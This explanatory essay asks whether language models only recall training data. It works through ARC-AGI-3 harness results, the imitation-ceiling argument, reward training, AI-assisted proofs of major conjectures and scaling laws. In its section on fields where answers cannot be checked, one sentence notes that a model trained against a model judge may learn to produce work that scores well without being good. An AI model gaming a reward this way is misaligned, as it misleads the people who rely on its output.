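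Many models have not made this jump. In October and November, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on the games, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 2.6% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%. Inkling 2 Small had scored 81.7% on the second set of grid puzzles, so a high score on those puzzles does not guarantee even a modest score on the games.

GPT-6 Astra also needed less experience with the games than people did. In an adapter run that scored 98.6%, it took fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models could complete the games. People are still far cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games in that test, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

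### What does the harness contribute?

OpenAI had drawn attention to the harness before Astra came out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's engineers because the same model had done well at commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Second, once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The public games are easier than the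 private ones, so the 38.3% isn't comparable with the official 7.8%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Astra's scores with reasoning turned off support this diagnosis. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off and only 17.5% at the lowest reasoning setting. This is probably because a model without hidden reasoning writes out its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning off.

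Much of the press coverage in September compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

Some harnesses do more than supply memory. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few of the public games. In early tests, it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that much of the useful strategy came from the researchers. ARC Prize keeps such systems off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the harness's designers.

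The provider adapter contains no strategies for the games. It preserves what the model worked out while playing, and the human testers also kept their memories between moves. Astra's need to remember its own thoughts is therefore weak evidence that it only retrieves patterns from its training data. The harness matters more to whether a model with fixed weights can learn as people do. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and no model has yet done that.

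### Practice on similar games

Developers may have trained their models on games like these. Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's sudden gain, according to The Decoder, which considers training aimed at such tasks a plausible cause. Opus 5 improved less on a private set of puzzles based on the video game *The Witness*, and it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when the puzzles combined rules in less familiar ways. Astra's progress was also uneven. According to TNW, it scored 61 on a broad index of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced.

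Specialised systems can achieve substantial scores in ARC Prize's own competition. Faisal reports that the winning entry on the games, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. On the second set of grid puzzles, a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That network is far smaller than commercial LLMs and is not generally intelligent.

If Astra did practise on thousands of similar games, it would score lower on Chollet's formula, because the practice would count as experience in the denominator. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken in the game itself. Astra may therefore be much less efficient by Chollet's definition, on which the test is based, than its high test score suggests. The score also leaves out the human testers' years of experience, but few of them can have played thousands of games made to resemble these.

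Even so, a model that had practised on similar games could not do well on the private ones through recall in the narrow sense, because they were not available to copy and their mechanics mostly differ from those of the public games. It must have learned something general about how to explore, test a guess and plan. This is generalisation to new games of a familiar kind. The *Witness* results give reason to doubt that such generalisation always extends to less familiar kinds of problem, at least for Opus 5.

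### Tidy worlds and symbolic notes

The games are much tidier than most real problems. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single observation can establish a rule, and every level has a definite end. A scientist or a manager often has to act on noisy evidence and decide what would count as success. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

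Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game. One note, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded where the player stood, that it was carrying nothing and which way it faced. Others listed the exact order in which to lengthen or shorten parts of a mechanism. In a maze game where it could run code, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then extended it to handle fighting and moving guards as it met them. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

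Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, which represent objects and rules explicitly. In comments gleem quotes in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product, Astra, now creates and manipulates such models. If he is right about what Astra does, this supports his view of what AI was missing, but it also counts against the claim that LLMs only recall. GPT-5.5 had treated one unfamiliar game as Breakout, whereas Astra wrote down the rules of the game it was playing and used them to plan. Astra presumably learned to write code and notation from its training data, which is recall in the broad sense, but it had to discover the rules of each new game by playing.

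## Can a model trained on human work find what no human knew?

A model might learn unfamiliar games quickly and still never discover anything, because people wrote most of what it learned from. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, an online essay from late 2023, argues that imitation has a ceiling. ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden runaway in machine intelligence.)

### The imitation ceiling

The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives every possible next token exactly the probability it has in human writing. A perfect model would therefore perfectly imitate the people who wrote the text, including their mistakes. The essay describes a hypothetical network large enough to simulate a person with an IQ of 1,000, though it says so high a figure probably doesn't mean much. No such person has written anything, so the network has nothing to imitate at that level and would often simulate an average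 person extremely accurately instead.

The essay allows that a model could improve somewhat on human work. A large model could learn to write in one pass the kind of text that groups of people produce through long editing and debate, such as encyclopedia articles. It could also extrapolate from clever people to slightly cleverer ones. People can easily guess that a cleverer person would work faster and make fewer mistakes, but they struggle to guess which unsolved problems that person could solve. The essay cites Hollywood's unconvincing geniuses as an example of how badly people imagine someone cleverer. It generously estimates that extrapolation might reach an IQ of about 240.

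Regardless of these numbers, the argument is weak because it assumes that predicting a text takes no more ability than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gave a counterexample in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023). A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as 10,403 = 101 × 103. The page's author only had to multiply the primes, but a model reads the product first and has to factorise it to predict what comes next, which is much harder when the numbers are large. Pretraining will not teach a model to factorise very large numbers, but it does reward abilities that the text's writers didn't need.

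The ceiling also applies only if the model answers as a typical person would and its training ends with imitation. Developers can change both.

### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers on human chess games. The models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not play better than those players.

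A majority vote explains how this can happen. Suppose a position offers two tempting moves, and each player has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. If eleven players choose independently, the majority is right 75% of the time, because correct choices usually outnumber mistakes. With 101 players, the figure is 98%.

A model that has learned from thousands of such players can reproduce their vote by itself. It gives the better move a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. If the software picks moves at those rates, the model plays like one of its teachers. But the software can raise both probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale them to add up to 1. At T = 0.1, the better move's share rises from 60% to about 98%, and as T approaches zero, the model always plays it. Zhang and colleagues' models outplayed their teachers only at low temperatures.

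The vote fails when many players make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall into a trap, a majority vote of 101 players will avoid it only 2% of the time, and a low temperature makes the model fall into it more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model's training games were not varied enough for the mistakes to cancel out.

Averaging can therefore make a model better than any of its teachers, but only at choosing moves that many of them already favoured. A rating of 1,500 is also far below expert level. Someone who thinks models only recall could accept all of this and still say that the model is remembering its teachers' moves, with fewer of their mistakes.

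### Learning from a verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards goes further, because it doesn't need anyone to have favoured the right answer. Suppose a model writes eight attempts at a problem, and the verifier marks two of them 1 and the rest 0. A common version of the algorithm subtracts the average mark, 0.25, from each mark, so the right attempts get 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. It then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

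In symbols, the change to the weights is proportional to

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x; θ)

where rᵢ is the mark for attempt yᵢ at problem x, r̄ is the average mark, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights θ to make that attempt more likely.

The chess program Leela learned in a similar way from its own games, so human play did not limit how good it could become. Unlike Leela, an LLM starts from pretraining, which determines what it is likely to try.

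That starting point matters because the algorithm learns nothing when every attempt in a group fails. All the marks are then 0, so none differs from the average. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing a success. Practice on easier problems can raise that chance, but if it stays near zero, the training has almost nothing to reinforce.

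### Does reward training add ability?

The most influential argument that it doesn't came from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

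pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On a single attempt, the trained models did better. When both had many attempts, sometimes hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

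After training, the model solves problem A far more reliably, but it no longer produces the approaches that occasionally worked on problem B. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. They concluded that current training of this kind makes existing ability more reliable without adding new ways of reasoning. If they are right, this supports the defence of premise 3 that reward training only brings out what pretraining stored.

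One reply is that more attempts give a model more chances to guess the answer. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also right. On AIME problems, the trained model then stayed ahead even at large k. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess rarely passes the tests.

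Other replies changed the training. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for combining two of them correctly. The model could then handle longer combinations. Training it to copy correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect.

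Zhang, Neubig and Yue offered a way to reconcile these results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). In their controlled experiments, reward training raised pass@128 only when the problems were at the edge of what the model could already do. On easier problems the model only became more reliable, and on harder ones it had too few successes to learn from.

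The distinction between reliability and ability also breaks down for long problems. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10⁴⁶, so no feasible number of attempts would produce it. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 37%. The second model can therefore prove a theorem that the first can't, even though the first could, in a sense, already do every step. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 are long problems of this kind.

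### From looking up answers to finding them

In October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Marcus's *Erdosgate* describes how the claim was debunked within hours. GPT-5 had searched the web and found solutions that people had already published, which was useful but was recall in the narrow sense.

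De Toffoli and Duede (2026) write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that by May 2026, AI had disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture that was still open. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that if a polynomial map doesn't flatten or fold space anywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample fits in a social-media post, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. It works in more than two dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

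In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem, suggested that OpenAI might have plagiarised their work. OpenAI denies this. Benjamin Antieau, a mathematician at Northwestern University, says the AI followed an approach other people had been developing for years.

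Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI's models also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In November, the models proved how fast the work of multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers must grow with n. Andreas Maier (2026) explains that the exponent is exactly 9/4, although many researchers had expected 2.

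### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns how prime numbers thin out. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. The count of primes follows a smooth curve on average, and the hypothesis, if true, limits how far the count strays from that curve. Formally, the hypothesis is that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line, where the real part is ½.

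Claude's first attempt failed. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* describes how Jarred Sumner of Anthropic set an unreleased version of the model to work in late July. The model tried more than 600 approaches. When Sumner encouraged it to have more faith in its abilities, it replied that believing harder would not fix the problem. The team then made progress on a more modest, related question. Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine, later confirmed that progress with a more intuitive method and extended it.

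Alpöge's successful attempt took about six weeks, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished argument on 16 November, according to the newsletter thezvi, which reproduces much of his announcement. The proof derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of the points being counted. The polynomial's degree limits how many zeros it can have, which in turn limits the number of points.

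Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of "zero many times over". Alpöge says he steered Claude to a setting where a chain of operations called theta lifts might supply one, and that Claude worked out how long the chain should be. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested √X links, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the rest of the argument. It uses sums such as

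G(y) = Σₙ≤ᵧ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. G measures how far the primes up to y depart from their expected density. If the hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π. A zero with real part β greater than ½ would make G oscillate by about yᵝ, which eventually exceeds that limit.

The hard part of the proof shows that suitable combinations of such sums stay below roughly √y throughout certain ranges, each running from some large Y to Y³ᐟ². A zero to the right of the line would cause swings that exceed that bound somewhere in such a range, so no such zero exists. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so there are none to the left either.

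Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in it. According to their statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they checked that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that the code runs without errors, that it proves the hypothesis exactly as stated there, and that independent checking programs accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof also passed his own checks, as did a version that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude had cut to about 76,000 lines by 25 November.

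A complete explanation that people can follow is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the central arithmetic bound. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which relied heavily on AI and have not had a full independent human review. The widely repeated story that Alpöge had a 250,000-page version came from a joke, as he explains in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

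### The invariant subspace problem

The second case involved much less human guidance and led to a much shorter proof. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a linear way, such as a rotation or a stretch. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat piece of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. For example, the operator that swaps the two coordinates of a point maps the line x = y into itself.

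Every operator on a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two) has such a subspace. The problem is whether this is also true in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, the kind of space that quantum mechanics uses. The subspace must be closed, meaning it contains all its limit points, and the operator must be bounded, meaning there is a limit to how many times longer it can make a vector.

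Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem. Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved in 1954 that the answer is yes for one important class of operators, and Victor Lomonosov greatly extended their result in 1973. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in a broader class of spaces, but not in Hilbert spaces. In 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer is yes for Hilbert spaces, but withdrew it after someone found a gap. Enflo announced another proof of the same answer in 2023.

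On 14 November 2026, an internal Anthropic research model found an operator on a Hilbert space that has no invariant subspace except the two trivial ones, the origin and the whole space. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, worked with Claude on the presentation, and published a five-page paper on 2 December with Claude as its author.

Claude built the operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, which act on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces and send everything to zero when applied enough times. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related but easier question. That question concerned subspaces preserved by every operator that commutes with the given one, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. An operator can have no such subspaces and still have ordinary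 invariant subspaces. OpenAI had kept the blocks of its operator separate, but Claude linked copies of the same block through small disturbances.

The paper's operator and the one in the Lean code differ in some details, including the sense in which each is a limit. No program can certify that a formal statement means what it was intended to mean. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) addressed that question separately by unpacking every definition in the Lean statement and confirming that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The audit also reran the proof through three checkers. It links to a written walkthrough by the mathematician Cătălin Badea, so the proof is already accessible to experts.

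### Did the models recall these proofs?

Nobody had written these proofs down, so no model could have retrieved them whole. Experts had recently claimed that every operator has an invariant subspace, so a model that repeated them would have given the wrong answer to the invariant subspace problem. Alessandro Masullo, who worked without AI, took a rival approach to the Riemann hypothesis in a long, unfinished manuscript. But Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report that his method is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's.

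The models did build on known methods. The Riemann proof draws on Stepanov's method and much existing number theory, and the operator without invariant subspaces starts from OpenAI's construction. El Mostrador quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, as saying after the Navier–Stokes result that AI extends what people can prove but not the range of ideas they can explore. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, also judges that Claude used a lot of mathematics in the Riemann proof without inventing a new kind.

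Terence Tao, one of the most prominent mathematicians, had set a slightly different standard in March. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him as expecting a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Root.cz describes a surprising connection in the proof between the distribution of primes and elliptic curves, a kind of curve central to modern number theory. On that description, the proof seems to provide the new connection Tao described.

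Most human mathematics is also recombination. Suppose someone knows 1,000 techniques and a proof uses 20 of them in order. There are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, nearly all useless, and a person who knows every technique still doesn't know which sequence to try. Finding a useful one takes more than retrieval in the narrow sense. Calling that search "recall" uses the word in the broad sense, which makes premise 2 hard to defend.

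### Guidance, understanding and good questions

Critics also question how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's work. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, said that Alpöge seemed to have played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge agrees that he guided Claude at first, but says it far outpaced him near the end. Claude's failure in July suggests that expert guidance helped, although other useful results had also appeared since then, including OpenAI's in October. The objection weakens any claim that AI could have done this alone. It gives less support to the argument that models only recall, because Alpöge had no finished proof for Claude to repeat. It also applies less to the invariant subspace result, because Anthropic credits its model with finding that argument.

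De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand, share and check for themselves, and that a formal proof nobody can follow does not do what mathematicians want from one. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University made a similar point when he said that the Riemann proof does not answer the question "why?" These are good reasons to want a better explanation of the proof, but they concern its value to people, and a proof can be correct and new before anyone understands it. Some of the difficulty may also come from poor presentation. Alpöge admits that the code is full of "garbage", and Sernau's team removed 99.6% of it within five days.

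A third objection is that AI answers questions but doesn't ask them. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) recounts a fellow researcher telling him that AI can't be truly creative because it has never come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. He adds that AI could hardly have met the new standard yet, because a problem takes years to gain such prestige and the best models have been able to do independent research for less than a year.

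Anyone who had named the Riemann hypothesis as the test beforehand can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts. About five weeks before the announcement, Tao said that a proof needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a possible date. Forecasters expected one in about 2035. The accusation is less fair to someone who always thought that asking good questions was harder, since solving Riemann's problem doesn't test that. Proving a theorem does involve asking smaller questions, such as how long a chain of theta lifts should be, but choosing a problem that will still matter in a century is a different skill, and nobody can judge it quickly.

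### Where nobody can check the answer

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* includes a postscript, added soon afterward, that exempts mathematics, simulated environments and perhaps programming from the ceiling. In these fields, a computer can check an answer quickly and with little computation, so a model can train on its own successes and may become far better than any person. According to the essay, too few other fields probably work this way to cover all of science or reach AGI. It suggests that AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 might exist long before equally able AI scientists.

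Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction but finds it much less reassuring. As thezvi quotes him, he thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof will make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI's ability to build AI. Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

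Slow feedback is one obstacle. Rubinstein's most thorough check of the shortened Riemann proof took five hours, but a clinical trial can take years. A model that needed 1,000 attempts to find a working drug therefore could not learn from trials as it learns from a proof checker. Simulations help only as far as they match reality. People may not agree on whether a wedding or a business strategy succeeded, even afterwards. Developers can train another model to judge such work, but the first model may then learn to produce work that scores well without being good.

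Skills from checkable fields might still carry over to others, since learning to notice one's own mistakes or to abandon a failing approach should help with many kinds of problem. The evidence so far is mixed, as the gap between Claude Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 and on the *Witness* puzzles suggests. Theoretical physics is partly checkable. A proof checker could confirm that general relativity follows from Einstein's assumptions, but astronomers had to observe an eclipse in 1919 to test whether starlight bends as the theory predicts.

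## Does scaling ever bring a change of kind, or only of degree?

Reward training and scale are the two explanations of how models got from completing paragraphs to proving theorems. For years, developers scaled models by giving each generation more weights, text and computation. Premise 3 of the recall argument is that this adds only speed and accuracy. Even if the premise is true, it may rule out less than it seems to, as the example of the 1,000-step proof suggests.

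### What the scaling law predicts

A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and computation. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every word a writer will choose. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

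Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original estimates of the constants were off, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.974. With ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens, the loss would be 1.886. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the larger model would need 100 times as much computation. The typical probability it gives to the correct next token would be 15.2%, up from 13.9% for Chinchilla.

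The improvement looks small because most of the loss is E, the part that no model can remove. The part above E falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. The formula also shows why increasing model size alone isn't enough. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training data.

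The formula does not always forecast even loss well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes Hoffmann's data well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to the training runs that used less computation, it predicted the larger runs poorly, and the predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew.

More importantly for premise 3, the law does not predict abilities. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unpredictable. Suppose one token in a thousand is the crucial step of a hard calculation, and a model's chance of getting it right rises from 1% to 90%. That improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.0045.

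### Sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They thought no scaling law could have predicted the abilities they found. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then did much better. Writing out intermediate steps helped with maths word problems only once models had roughly 100 billion weights.

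On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a larger model was enough to fix a failure that had seemed to need a new kind of network. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general type with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed.

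A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps were a mirage. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that all-or-nothing measures make abilities seem to appear suddenly, while continuous measures show smooth and predictable progress. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, every step must be right, and mistakes are independent:

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of completing the task |
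|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Someone who counts mistakes sees steady improvement. Someone who counts completed tasks sees almost nothing and then a sudden leap.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring explained the jumps. On six of their tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because multiple-choice tests also showed jumps. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the scoring explanation on two collections of exam questions by replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability the model gave to the correct choice. Performance still stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then began to rise.

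Some thresholds are real no matter how performance is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Such limits matter less for reasoning models, which can get around some of them by writing out intermediate steps.

The scoring dispute favours premise 3 in one respect. A jump in scores is not evidence that anything new has happened inside a network, because a smooth gain in accuracy can produce the same jump. But a new method can also develop gradually. In the small network that Nanda and colleagues decoded, the procedure for addition formed gradually while accuracy on new sums stayed low.

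The other lesson is that calling a change "only" one of degree can understate it. All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, because a proof with one false step is not a proof, and a program with one serious bug may be useless. A gain from 90% to 99% accuracy per step is a change of degree, but anyone who relied on the model for work where every step must be right would have good reason to call the result a new ability.

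### Loss and ability in recent models

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that they are central to progress in AI. He describes pretraining as building a compressor for a very large body of data. Chiang used much the same comparison to explain what ChatGPT lacked.

The figures measure how well models predict held-out code from OpenAI's internal codebase, so they are not comparable with Hoffmann's. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could benefit from writing out its reasoning, had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI had also been giving its models open mathematical problems, and according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), they began to solve them once the company moved to a model with a loss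 of about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

In a comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further important abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A smooth loss curve is therefore a poor guide to what a model will be unable to do.

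It is also unclear how much of the change the lower loss caused, since OpenAI was improving its reward training at the same time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of loss with scores on a broad index of capabilities:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
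| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either model but scored well below o3. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in three versions of Claude Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

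These numbers partly support both sides. In 2024, Chollet and Knoop argued that more scale would not let LLMs learn new skills, and o3's success on their puzzles came with hardly any improvement in text prediction. They were right that something other than larger pretraining was needed. But o3 is itself an LLM, and it succeeded through further training and longer reasoning, so the result doesn't support a general verdict on LLMs. Scale also helped somewhat, since GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o.

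### The case for a scaling wall

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) describes an apparent flash of insight from ChatGPT as retrieval and argues that scale alone will not lead to AGI. His evidence is a curve of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, against training computation. The curve passes 90%, which he takes as a stand-in for AGI, at about 10²⁵ operations and levels off near 95%. Beyond 10²⁷ operations, he expects ten times more computation to add less than one percentage point.

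Shukla anchored this curve to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and borrowed one exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues. Two points can't determine where a curve levels off. He found that several other families of curve agreed, but the ones he names also level off, so the plateau came largely from his choice of curves. Any curve must also flatten on an exam with a maximum score of 100%, which reflects the exam's limit more than the model's. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors, which in the 50-step example makes success about 15 times as likely.

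The choice of 90% is also a problem because, on Shukla's figures, reaching it takes about as much computation as he assumes for Claude 4.1, a 2025 model that few people would call AGI. His figure for Claude 4.1 may also be wrong. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has since said outsiders generally overestimate the computation behind Claude.

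Progress did not slow after Shukla's paper. On the index in Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The best score rose by about 0.9 points a month before the paper and about 1.3 a month in the half-year after it. Most of the mathematical discoveries came later still. Shukla correctly expected progress to continue by other routes, including longer reasoning and better training after pretraining.

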